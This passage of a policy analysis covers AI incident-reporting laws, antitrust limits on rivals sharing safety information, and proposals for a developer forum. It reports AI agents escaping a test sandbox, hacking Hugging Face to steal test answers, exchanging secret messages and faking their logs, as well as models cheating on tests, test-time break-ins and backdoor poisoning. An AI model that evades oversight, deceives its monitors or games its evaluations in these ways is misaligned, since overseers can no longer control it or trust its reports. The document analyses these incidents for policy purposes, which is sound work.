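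Large developers must also send California summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. This requirement may have produced more documentation than incident reporting has. The summaries are due every three months unless the company chooses another reasonable schedule. Only officials with a specific need may read them. The requirement covers only assessments that a company has carried out, so developers can reduce what they have to submit by doing less assessment.

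### Who knew what about the Hugging Face break-in

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on two models, one of them unreleased. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills in an environment that should have kept them off the internet. Without being told to, they broke in to get the test answers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI detects irregular activity in its systems |
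| June–July | OpenAI's agents reach the internet and break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
| 21 July | OpenAI says that its agents were responsible |
| 27 July | Hugging Face publishes a technical timeline |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses that its models broke into three organisations during tests |
| 10 August | A California official says OpenAI did not have to report the incident |
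| Late August | METR and Redwood Research, two AI research nonprofits, publish an independent report |

It is still unclear what OpenAI knew before July. According to Mission Local, the independent investigators looked only at the period from 26 June to 13 July and agreed, at OpenAI's request, not to examine how well its safeguards or its own investigation had worked. It is not known whether the activity in May was an early sign of what happened to Hugging Face. Reuters also linked OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed.

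### Did the law require a report?

Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, argue that state law may not have required OpenAI to report the break-in. They use the definition that all three states share, although only California's law was in force. Nobody died or was hurt, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the fourth kind of incident, deception by a model, could apply, and it requires three conditions to hold at once.

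First, the model must have used deception against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring. When Arnold and Llerena wrote in July, nothing public showed whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had just used every available means to finish the task. The independent report in August found that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Developers use these logs to see what their agents have done, so faking them looks very much like deception aimed at monitoring. This condition is therefore now much easier to meet.

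Second, the deception must have happened outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was running an evaluation that measured hacking skill inside a closed environment. Arnold and Llerena found no sign that OpenAI had designed it to provoke an attack on a real company, and they think the condition is arguably met. This seems right, because companies test their strongest models before anyone else can use them, and a law that exempted everything that happened during any evaluation would not cover a lot of alarming behaviour.

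The third condition, that the incident shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, is the hardest to meet. Two of the three kinds of conduct in California's definition of catastrophic risk describe this incident fairly well: a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. But the incident involved stealing the answers to a test, which is far below the scale of harm in the definition, such as killing 50 people. Arnold and Llerena add that almost any improvement in a model's abilities makes its potential mistakes more serious, so a very loose reading of this condition would cover nearly everything.

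But the condition concerns risk, not damage already done. About 700 agents joined the attack, which suggests that a developer can unintentionally lose control of many agents at once. One could reasonably conclude that the danger was materially greater than people had thought, but a careful lawyer could still advise OpenAI that it had no obligation to the state.

Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services agreed with that lawyer, saying at the August hearing that the incident "did not meet the threshold". That was before the independent report revealed the faked logs, but the office does not seem to have changed its position. It later told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

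Arnold and Llerena object that the test is circular. Officials often cannot tell whether a model deceived its developer, or whether the risk has increased, until they have the facts a report would contain. In practice the developer first decides whether an incident counts, and it has the most to lose from deciding that it does.

A report would have added little in this case, even if the law had required one. If OpenAI discovered by 21 July that it was responsible, the 15-day reporting period would have ended by 5 August. OpenAI had by then told the public more than California's short form requires. The duty would matter more for a developer that chose not to disclose an incident.

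The form also omits most of what an investigator would want to know. Arnold and Llerena list questions about how long OpenAI took to notice the breach, how soon it warned those affected, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and what it would change before it resumed testing. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI as part of a broader inquiry into its incidents, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The week before, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted in unexpected ways with websites of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau.

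### California starts to widen the duty

OpenAI asked California for a stricter law after the Hugging Face break-in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wanted developers to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential information. The break-in closely fits that description.

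On 18 September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies to recommend changes, including ways to make companies report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). In letters to the governor in October, Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about how to stop a dangerous model, but both supported widening incident reporting to include cases where models get around restrictions or act without authorization, according to a Russian-language news report, *Anthropic и OpenAI предложили разные способы остановки опасных ИИ* (2026).

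OpenAI and Anthropic may have asked for a duty to report failures because they had already disclosed their own. Arnold and Llerena point out that when reporting is voluntary, a company that offers information gets more scrutiny than one that does not. A common duty would subject less candid rivals to the same scrutiny. The two companies may also think that the public needs to know.

Governor Newsom's advisers published their recommendations on 18 November. According to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), the recommendations would expand incident reporting, require independent testing, and let the state order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model in an emergency. These are still proposals, although Newsom has suggested a special legislative session on AI safety. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB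 53, Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues (2026) also conclude that California will have to make sure government receives enough information about serious incidents.

### A test model applies for visas

The federal government reacted more sharply to a different incident. An Anthropic model submitted visa applications while being tested, according to a State Department spokesman quoted in *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026). This incident too would probably fall outside the state laws. It seems to have caused no injury, and the laws' fourth category covers deception of the developer, whereas a false visa application would deceive the government.

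President Trump had announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). In its first action, prompted by the visa applications, the force told AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and correct it immediately. Its leaders warned that "delayed notification" and a failure to take responsibility would "not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

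The task force's warning probably did not create a legal duty, because a task force normally needs a law, or a regulation that a law authorises, to bind private companies. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting on 15 October, and by then the White House had announced no penalty for staying silent. Even the accord that AI executives signed with Trump in September is only "morally binding", in his words.

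Companies may comply anyway, because Andrew Ferguson, one of the force's four leaders, also runs the Federal Trade Commission, which can investigate them on other grounds. But the request doesn't specify which events to report, how soon to report them, or what happens to the information afterwards.

Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary and another of the four leaders, is to build the reporting system, which may provide more detail. It should give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, a much wider range than the state laws cover and closer to what a forum would need. But developers may hesitate to describe a new weakness to a defence department that might prefer to exploit it.

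The force adopted its charter at the same meeting, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle the technology. That period ends in mid-February 2027. The force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use risks, and the control of models.

### The bills in Congress

Congress could settle the legal question by passing a reporting law. Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Incident Reporting Act on 25 June, before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Because the bill covers attempts by models to evade human oversight or bypass safeguards, it would probably have applied to that incident even though nobody got hurt. Developers would also have to report thefts of model weights, even if nobody was injured. The Commerce Department would have to send the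 most serious reports to Congress within 48 hours, according to PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026). Moran hoped a separate bill on reporting would move faster than a comprehensive one, but his bill does not appear to have passed either chamber.

Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte introduced the more comprehensive bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would require developers to report safety incidents, publish information about their models, plan for severe risks and submit to independent reviews. The original version would have replaced the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois with federal rules, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). In September Obernolte was hoping for a committee hearing in November.

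Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November. Lau and colleagues describe Trahan's new version of the bill, which would expand incident reporting and override only state laws that are less strict. Obernolte, a Republican, had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him. Any bill that Congress doesn't pass before the new members take their seats in January will have to be reintroduced.

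Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Development Act would combine a framework for testing models before release with a voluntary reporting system. Warner happened to introduce it on 21 July, the day OpenAI admitted responsibility. Under the bill, OpenAI could still have said nothing. An official channel might have made reporting easier, but mobile phone companies had such a channel from 1999 to 2003 and many did not use it properly.

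The House has also passed a defence bill that would create an AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme across the Pentagon. Meanwhile, a new caucus of more than two dozen House members, with Moran as one of its three chairs, plans to investigate the causes of AI incidents by calling its contacts in industry and the intelligence community. This suggests that companies' reports are not reaching those members.

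### How wide should a duty be?

California's definition is so narrow that it may have produced no reports. A broad definition could lead companies to spend time on reports that nobody learns from, as Adam Thierer warned when objecting to sweeping disclosure rules.

The number of reports a rule produces depends heavily on its exact wording, as Anthropic's search of its own records shows. After OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic reviewed 141,000 logs of its tests and found three cases in which its models had got into real organisations' systems. Its cyber threats policy manager, Kyla Guru, described the review at the August hearing, according to the transcript in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026). A rule that required a report whenever a model entered an outside system without permission would have produced only three reports from those logs.

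Moran's bill could be read as requiring a report of every attempt to bypass a safeguard, which could produce far more reports. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tests. If each attempt counted, a single round of testing might generate hundreds of reports, and the few that mattered would be hard to find. American telephone regulators had a milder version of this problem for a decade, when minor outages inflated their data.

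Arnold and Llerena accept that reporting has costs but think careful rules can keep them low. A law could require a brief notice for a wide range of events and a detailed report only for the serious ones. Companies could send less urgent reports in batches and give only a simple notice while still dealing with an emergency. Regulators could also drop a kind of event from the list of reportable events once they understood it well. Without that flexibility, a list written in 2026 would soon be outdated, because models and the ways they fail change quickly.

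SB 53 exempts incident reports from public-records requests, but it does not stop a prosecutor or someone suing the company from using a report as evidence. In Illinois, companies must send their reports to the attorney general, who can also seek penalties against them. Wei and Heim's review of other industries suggests that this legal risk will make companies more guarded.

Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society has argued that good reporting can help a company's defence. This is most plausible for a company that found a problem and fixed it quickly. It is less plausible for a company that ignored warnings, and the public most needs reports from companies like that. Lawmakers could protect the report itself from use in court while leaving the underlying facts open to investigation, but a company would still worry that a candid report would show investigators where to look.

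Sean McGregor, who launched a public database of AI incidents, told Bloomberg Government that without good government statistics, people will blame even the most responsible company for harm done by the least responsible. Careful developers therefore have some reason to want their competitors' failures on record, if the record lets people compare companies. California's summary will not allow that comparison because it will be combined and anonymised.

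### What reaches other developers

Every duty described here requires a company to report to government. California may pass an incident report to its legislature, its governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but the law does not mention other developers. New York's office may share reports with other government agencies. Moran's bill would send information to the Commerce Department and then to Congress. The EU's AI Act allows the European Commission and member states to make confidentiality agreements with other countries. American officials might therefore one day learn about an American company's incident from European officials, though the company's competitors would not necessarily hear about it.

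A yearly summary is a poor substitute. It could arrive almost a year after an incident, when the developer may already have replaced the model. It must also leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets or cybersecurity, which could include the details another developer needs to check its own systems. Because there are so few frontier developers, the state may have to remove even more to keep a report anonymous.

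The Hugging Face case shows how much a competitor can gain from faster and fuller information. OpenAI's incident led Anthropic to search its own test logs and find serious failures that it had missed. Anthropic disclosed its three break-ins nine days after OpenAI's announcement. According to Guru, it also stopped the testing, notified the organisations and brought in an outside group to review what had happened. Supporters of a forum want disclosures to prompt this kind of search at other companies.

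That result came from OpenAI's public disclosure, made after Hugging Face had already announced the intrusion, and not from any reporting law. If OpenAI had only sent California a confidential report, the state would have had no explicit power to warn Anthropic, and the first official summary would not have been due until January 2027. Anthropic might have found the break-ins some other way, but its models could also have kept entering other organisations' systems in the meantime.

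Public disclosure is a limited way to warn rivals, because a company may avoid it when no outside victim is likely to expose the incident, and some details are too useful to attackers to publish. Arnold and Llerena recommend letting governments pass information to vulnerable companies as well as to the public. An agency with that power could have privately told each developer in July to check its own test logs, without naming OpenAI or explaining how its agents got out.

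## Competition law and rivals who share safety information

Developers in a forum would talk to each other regularly, which they don't have to do when an agency passes on a warning. Competition law (called antitrust law in the United States) limits what rivals may tell each other and what they may agree to do. The law allows most of what a safety forum would need, but lawyers often can't say in advance exactly where the limits lie, and mistakes are expensive.

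### What the law forbids outright and what it weighs

The Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. American courts treat a few kinds of agreement between competitors, such as those to fix prices, rig bids or divide up customers, as unlawful whatever the companies' reasons. Executives can go to prison for making such agreements, and customers can sue for three times what they lost.

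Exchanging information is not on that list. The Supreme Court confirmed in 1978, in a case about plasterboard makers, that courts should judge an exchange by its purpose and effects, an approach called the rule of reason. A court will be more suspicious if the information concerns current or future prices or identifies individual companies, or if only a few companies supply the market.

In 1925 the US Supreme Court allowed cement makers to warn each other about building contractors who were cheating them by ordering more cement than a job needed. But in 1969 it ruled against cardboard box makers who told each other, on request, the latest price they had quoted to a customer. The box makers had not agreed to charge the same price, but a few sellers dominated the market and the exchange kept prices steady. A developer that warns a rival about a user who is abusing its model is in much the same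 position as the cement makers.

Article 101 of the EU's main treaty makes a similar distinction. Some conduct restricts competition "by object", so a regulator need not prove that it affected the market. For all other conduct, the regulator must prove such an effect. Companies can then defend the restriction if its benefits outweigh the harm and customers get a fair share of those benefits. Fines can reach 10% of a company's worldwide turnover.

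EU law is stricter than American law when competitors only exchange information. In a 2009 case about Dutch mobile phone companies, the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting can be enough for a violation, and that courts may presume a company used what it heard. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines say that exchanging future prices, or future product features that matter to customers, can be a restriction by object, which is illegal without proof that it harmed competition. A developer that tells its rivals what its next model will do and when it will be released comes close to such an exchange.

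In 2006 the Court of Justice took a more lenient view of a Spanish register in which lenders shared borrowers' credit histories. It said such a register does not normally restrict competition if the market is not highly concentrated, the lenders stay anonymous, and every lender can join on equal terms. A forum of five or six frontier developers would fail the first condition and would have difficulty meeting the second. It could still be lawful, but its members would have to defend its effects on competition.

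### Why safety is not a defence

In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court refused to consider whether this was true, because competitors can't defend a restriction by arguing that competition itself is harmful. AI developers would be making a very similar argument if they defended an agreement to slow down by saying that racing makes them careless. Models of AI races give that argument some support, but an American court would probably refuse to consider it.

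Technical talks can also break competition law. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million over meetings with Daimler about cleaning diesel exhaust. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies were allowed to develop the technology together, but they had illegally agreed not to compete on cleaning exhaust better than the law required. Developers who compare their safeguards in a forum could make the same mistake if they all settle on the least protection that any of them thinks acceptable.

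### The 2014 statement

In April 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said antitrust law should not stop companies from sharing legitimate information about cyber threats. They reasoned that such information is usually very technical and quite different from prices or business plans, so sharing it is unlikely to harm competition. They said they would judge such sharing under the rule of reason.

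The same reasoning applies to much of what AI developers want to share, including network addresses and jailbreaks. But the statement is about attacks on computer systems, and it doesn't discuss what a model can do, how a developer trained it, or whether a developer should release it.

It is also only a policy statement, so it doesn't bind state attorneys general or private parties, who can bring their own antitrust cases, and the agencies can withdraw it. In December 2024 they withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000.

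### The 2015 Act and its expiry dates

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gave firmer protection to companies that share information, but did not require them to share it. According to Mayer Brown (2025), the act exempts the sharing of cyber threat indicators and defensive measures from antitrust law. It also protects companies from other lawsuits over sharing and keeps the information out of public-records requests.

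The Act does not permit rivals to exchange prices, costs, customer lists or plans for future competition. It also defines a threat as an unauthorised attempt to harm a computer system or the data on it, which is a poor fit for AI. That definition covers the man who used a chatbot to break into hospital networks, and would cover the weakness that let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face. The Act doesn't cover a warning about someone who asks a chatbot how to make a virus more contagious, because that person isn't attacking a computer system. It also doesn't cover the discovery that a training method leads models to hide their mistakes.

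Distillation is a borderline case under the Act, which excludes conduct that only breaks a consumer agreement. The copier breaches the developer's terms, but mostly by asking the model ordinary questions. The case for coverage is stronger if the copier also uses fake accounts or evades security controls. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information, thinks the existing definitions could cover much of what AI needs, but he also said in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) that Congress should add definitions for things like distillation.

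The Act has lapsed twice, from 1 October to 12 November 2025 and from 31 January to 3 February 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). The February extension applied retroactively, according to Mondaq's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*, but a company deciding whether to share during a lapse could not have counted on that. A law approved on 2 September moved the expiry date to 11 December 2026, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). The Act is therefore in force in early December but is due to expire within days.

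A longer extension of the Act has wide support but has stalled. Section 1706 of the House's annual defence bill would extend the Act through 2035, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Letter to Congress on the Fiscal Year 2027 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, won't accept a long renewal unless it also stops officials from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Another temporary spending law looks likely, and earlier ones included short extensions of the Act.

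The lapses are a rough test of how much legal protection matters. Daniel told Roll Call that he had not seen "too much change" in sharing without a long-term extension, though the uncertainty may have discouraged new organisations from starting. This is one person's impression, and companies with established habits might not change them over six weeks. In a November report by Congress's audit office, experts said uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies were reluctant to share information about AI tools, according to Bureaucracy Times. Both accounts could be right, because the Act covers ordinary cyber threats far more clearly than it covers AI.

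### The Schiff–Banks bill, clause by clause

The *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act*, which U.S. Senators Schiff and Banks introduced in July 2026, would fill much of this gap. It protects exchanges between any two or more "non-Federal entities", so it would cover small developers and outside researchers as well as the largest companies. The bill permits them to share information but does not require them to.

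**Covered risks.** The information has to relate to one of six risks:

- a hostile foreign state, such as China, or a company it controls steals, copies or uses AI in a way that seriously threatens national security
- AI substantially helps someone make or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapons
- AI disrupts critical infrastructure badly enough to affect security or public health
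- AI substantially reduces people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down
- AI improves itself, or helps to improve other AI, in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above
- AI is vulnerable to unauthorised access that creates a substantial risk of any of the above, or that benefits a hostile state

The fourth item is the most important for a safety forum, because it covers a model that deceives its developer even if there has been no attack. The list omits ordinary fraud, harassment and sexual abuse material. Developers could still warn each other about a fraudster under ordinary competition law, but without the bill's protection.

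Companies must share information for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, which the bill defines as allowing no more than an "insubstantial part" to serve other purposes. The bill doesn't define "insubstantial". A ten-page account of a model's escape from a test environment might contain only one paragraph on how the model planned its attack, but that paragraph could be very valuable to a rival's research.

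A company that receives information keeps its protection only if it uses the information for security and has reasonable internal controls against other uses. For example, it could let its security staff read a report but keep it from the people who plan new models. At a small developer, though, the same people may do both jobs. The sender keeps its protection even if the recipient is careless, which should make senders less nervous.

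The exemption is a defence that a company raises after someone has taken it to court. The company must then prove that it more likely than not acted in good faith and solely for the purpose the exemption allows. Lawyers would therefore still want records of who said what and why. A researcher who wants to phone a rival about a flaw would get an answer from the legal department faster than today, but would probably still have to ask before calling.

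A separate clause of the bill lets companies agree to delay or limit the release, use, training or testing of AI if their only purpose is to reduce a covered risk. They must first send the head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division a written notice that describes the risk and the restriction, but they don't have to wait for an answer. Officials would have to keep the notice secret. If three developers found that their next models gave real help with making a virus, they could send the notice in the morning and agree to hold the models back that afternoon. The bill sets no limit on how long the delay may last.

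The Justice Department could ask a court to stop the companies. If they had met their burden of proof, the department would have to show that the delay was likely to increase AI security risks overall. Evidence that customers were paying more would not be enough.

The bill's sponsors say that price-fixing, market allocation and boycotts would remain illegal. However, the bill's ban on them applies only to sharing information, not to agreed delays. A secret price-fixing deal would still fail the exclusive-purpose test, but a delay that reduced a risk and also kept prices high would be much harder to challenge. The bill's ban also omits customer lists and plans for future competition, both of which are on the 2015 Act's list. This may be deliberate, since a list of banned users is a kind of customer list, but it gives developers less reason to keep release plans out of their discussions.

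The exemption for delays grew as the bill developed. The House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), from June, would have protected only exchanges of information for coordinating a delay, and would have required notice to both the FTC and the Justice Department. The Senate amendment in the Congressional Record (2026) for 13 July dropped the requirement to notify the FTC. Ten days later, the bill also protected agreements to delay. The earlier versions would have removed the exemption if the attorney general determined that the companies were acting in bad faith, whereas the bill leaves that decision to a court.

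The bill protects companies only from antitrust claims, whereas the 2015 Act also protects them from other lawsuits. If a developer told its rivals that its chatbot had helped a hacker for three weeks, nobody could treat that report as collusion under the bill. But a hospital that the hacker attacked could still obtain the report and use it in court.

### What happened to it in the defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so sponsors often try to attach other measures to it. Schiff and Banks filed their amendment to the Senate's version on 13 July, and the Senate "ordered [it] to lie on the table", which means only that it was available for a later vote. The Senate's defence bill failed a procedural vote the next day. The House passed its own version on 22 July.

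News reports suggest that the exemption got further than this. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reported that senators had secured it in the defence legislation earlier in the year. An unnamed source told Bloomberg, in a story carried by NDTV Profit, that the bill had been added to the defence bill. It is unclear which version the source meant, or whether the exemption is still in the defence bill.

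The separate House bill went to the Judiciary Committee, according to Policy Soup's *H.R. 9914*. The defence bill was still pending on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026). The exemption is therefore not law, and its sponsors have until the new Congress meets on 3 January to get it passed.

### Do developers need a waiver?

Much of the public argument confuses sharing warnings with agreeing to slow down. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked for a narrow waiver so that rivals could coordinate on safety measures, according to PYMNTS. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that the company's safety talks with Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*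 (Koenig, 2026).

Lehane is probably right about talks that stay on technical safety. Rivals may discuss how to test a model for dangerous abilities, and even write a shared standard, as long as each decides for itself what to build, when to release it and what to charge. No public evidence shows that the talks have gone beyond technical safety.

Unlike sharing safety information, a promise between rivals to hold back their products limits what customers can buy, and courts usually treat an agreement to restrict output much like an agreement on prices. Developers who want to slow down together do need a change in the law, though each can slow down alone without permission. Amodei therefore has the better argument if he wants to coordinate a joint slowdown.

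FTC chair Andrew Ferguson has accused the companies of "moat digging" and of "asking for barriers to entry". The charge is weak when applied to sharing a list of hackers' network addresses, which doesn't stop anyone from starting an AI company. It is stronger when applied to shared standards that only a rich company can meet. It applies only partly to an agreed delay, which also gives companies outside the agreement time to catch up. But the Schiff–Banks bill also covers limits on the "use" of AI, so a few leading companies could perhaps agree to stop selling access to their best models to smaller companies that build on them, if they could prove a security purpose.

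The exclusion that smaller companies fear has long been an issue in antitrust law. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, a news-sharing cooperative of newspapers, because its rules let members block their local competitors from joining. In 1988 it refused to shield steel companies from antitrust liability after they recruited about 230 people to vote at a fire-safety association's meeting to keep plastic pipes for electrical wiring out of a safety code. A forum that members needed to compete would invite similar lawsuits if it turned away qualified companies. Existing law therefore gives small developers some protection, though a lawsuit takes years.

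The Internet Governance Project goes further than Lehane and calls the legal roadblocks a "myth". It points out that US agencies have maintained for more than two decades that legitimate sharing of cybersecurity information doesn't violate antitrust law. That is a good argument about technical threat information, but it doesn't settle how the law treats a report that describes an unreleased model, and it doesn't address delays.

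Mistaken fears can stop companies from sharing too. Lawfare says that before 2015 company lawyers in almost every industry advised against sharing, and that perceived risk held sharing back "even if not grounded in actual risk". A clear statute is an easy way to remove an unfounded fear, but the decline of Automated Indicator Sharing suggests that legal protection is not enough to keep companies involved.

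Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, which supports the bill, argues that companies that can coordinate without legal risk "lose the excuse for staying silent". This is a sensible reason to pass the bill, but if a company was only using antitrust law as an excuse, the bill would not remove its real reason for staying silent.

### Would a legal duty protect the members?

A law that only required developers to attend a forum would give them little protection from antitrust liability. American courts are reluctant to assume that Congress meant to set antitrust law aside, and a duty to attend wouldn't require developers to discuss release dates. In Europe, the duty could even increase their legal risk. Under EU law, a company that hears rivals make an unlawful plan may count as part of it unless it openly distances itself, and a company that has to attend can't avoid this risk by skipping the meeting.

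A duty to disclose protects members better because it specifies what they must share. If Congress ordered developers to give each other the network addresses of banned hackers, a court would almost certainly reject an antitrust suit against a developer for obeying. But anything a member added voluntarily, including the context that often makes a warning useful, would still be subject to ordinary antitrust rules.

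EU law similarly lets a company rely on a legal duty as a defence only if the law left it no room to decide for itself. The EU's chemicals law shows how a legislature can compel competitors to share safety information. Until 2018, it put companies registering the same chemical into a "substance information exchange forum", where they had to share existing safety studies to avoid repeating animal tests. The law limited this sharing to technical data and barred the companies from exchanging production capacities, sales volumes or market shares. Competition law continued to apply inside the forum.

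States have less power to protect members than Congress does. If California set up a forum, its members would be safe from federal antitrust law only if the state clearly intended to displace competition and actively supervised what they did. In 2015 the Supreme Court refused to protect North Carolina's dental board, a state agency run mostly by practising dentists, after it tried to drive cheaper competitors out of teeth whitening. A forum run by AI developers under a state's name could also be denied protection.

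Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by requiring companies to share safety information and exempting that sharing from competition law. The Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) notes that lawmakers could require some companies to share threat information under the 2015 Act, and that the Act's protections would then cover the required sharing. To do the same for AI, lawmakers would need the wider definitions in the Schiff–Banks bill.

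### Does it help to have an official in the chair?

Having a government official chair a forum does not make its members immune from competition law. In the 1930s, large American oil companies bought surplus petrol to keep prices from falling. They argued in court that federal officials had known about the purchases and encouraged them. In 1940 the Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because the companies had not obtained approval in the way Congress had set out.

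Protection from competition law has to come from a statute, and some statutes require officials to be present when companies meet. During the COVID-19 pandemic, companies coordinated supplies of medical equipment under the Defense Production Act. The government ran the meetings, and the Act gave participants a defence against antitrust claims if they followed its rules.

Having an official chair the meetings probably makes open collusion less likely, because few executives would propose a price rise in front of someone who might testify about it. But the official can't hear what members say to each other outside the meetings. An official from a security agency may also fail to recognise that a release date is commercially sensitive, or may be so eager to learn what a new model can do that they ask questions whose answers rivals shouldn't hear. An antitrust lawyer would help more than a senior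 official who knows only about security.

Sometimes the government itself may want the companies to act together. The oil companies' experience suggests that government support would not protect members unless Congress had authorised the agreement. Members may still feel safe in agreeing if a White House official chairs a meeting and suggests that everyone hold back a certain kind of model.

### Five disclosures, from safe to risky

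The table applies these rules to five things one frontier developer might tell another. The last column assumes Congress passes the Schiff–Banks bill as introduced.

| Disclosure | Ordinary competition law | 2015 Act | Schiff–Banks bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| The payment card and network address of a man who used a chatbot to attack hospitals | Plainly safe | Covered | Covered |
| A quick test that catches models hiding their mistakes | Usually safe | Not covered | Probably covered |
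| A full account of how an agent escaped from its test environment | Depends on what it reveals about the model | Covers the security flaw | Covered if other purposes are insubstantial |
| A plan to delay a model until spring because it could help make weapons | Risky | Not covered | Unclear, and an agreement needs notice |
| A plan to raise prices to pay for better monitoring | Plainly risky | Excluded | Excluded |

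Developers can safely share the hospital attacker's details because they help the recipient protect itself and reveal almost nothing about how the sender competes. The developers must still decide separately whether to ban him. If they agreed not to serve anyone on a shared list, they would be organising a boycott, and a researcher listed by mistake could sue.

Sharing the quick test is nearly as safe. Doing so could reveal something about how the sender trains its models, but a developer can usually describe a test without describing the model that failed it. The danger would arise if the members later agreed not to do better than the test required.

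The escape is the hardest to classify, because an account of it mixes hazard information with capability information. If leaving out details of the model isn't enough to separate the two, the developer could give the account to an agency or an independent expert, who could then tell rivals what to check.

A developer may have an excellent reason to delay a release, but if it tells competitors about the delay, they learn when they will face a new product. A competitor might then take longer over its own safety tests, which would be good, or raise its prices until the release. The developer can warn others about a dangerous ability without giving its schedule. It can also announce the delay publicly, which is much safer legally because customers learn of it at the same time as rivals.

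Mentioning the price rise to the rival would be legally risky even if all the extra revenue went to safety. If the rival agreed to match it, both companies would be fixing prices, and their executives could go to prison. An American exemption would not protect any of these disclosures in Europe, where most frontier developers also sell their models and the European Commission would apply its own rules.

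## How a compulsory AI forum could be designed

Nobody seems to have published a full design for a forum that AI developers must join and must use to warn each other, but several proposals cover parts of one. They differ most on who should run the forum and whether a company's reports should be shared with its rivals.

### Four proposals

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024), which draws on interviews with 66 experts, proposes a government office called a coordinator to collect reports of dangerous AI capabilities, such as finding and exploiting software flaws without human help. Developers would be required to report, while outside researchers and whistleblowers could do so voluntarily. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the serious ones to working groups of agencies, companies and outside experts. Each group would cover one kind of risk,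 with health officials leading on biological weapons and CISA on hacking.

O'Brien and colleagues expect 100 to 1,000 reports a year, mostly from five to ten companies. They estimate that the office would need 15 staff and $8 million a year, or between $8,000 and $80,000 per report. That is less than the government spends on Automated Indicator Sharing.

*Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) proposes an AI threat fusion center where agencies and developers would exchange classified information. Hersman used to run the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which works against weapons of mass destruction. The proposal responds to a dispute in June 2026, when the US government forced Anthropic to take down its Mythos and Fable models for 18 days over what the company called a narrow jailbreak. Hersman argues that the two sides had no shared facts and improvised the rules. The center would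 begin with biological risks and would also test models in classified facilities. Companies would join voluntarily in return for benefits such as liability protection.

In *AI Integrity*, Banerjee and Aarne (2026) propose that the Department of Homeland Security set up an AI-ISAC that covers attacks on the models themselves. They cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents in the training data were enough to plant a hidden weakness in models of very different sizes. Developers train on much of the same public text and code, so one warning could help several of them remove the same documents. Banerjee and Aarne also want the department to create a safe harbor for such warnings, but the department would need authority from Congress to set antitrust law aside.

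The Frontier Model Forum recommends building on existing channels and keeping voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reports. It also wants the companies that must report to help define what counts as an incident. These companies know which definitions would work in practice, but they have an interest in narrow definitions.

| Proposal | Host | Members | Compulsory? | Who receives the information |
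|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | A government office | Developers report; agencies and others respond | Yes, for dangerous capabilities | Working groups for each risk |
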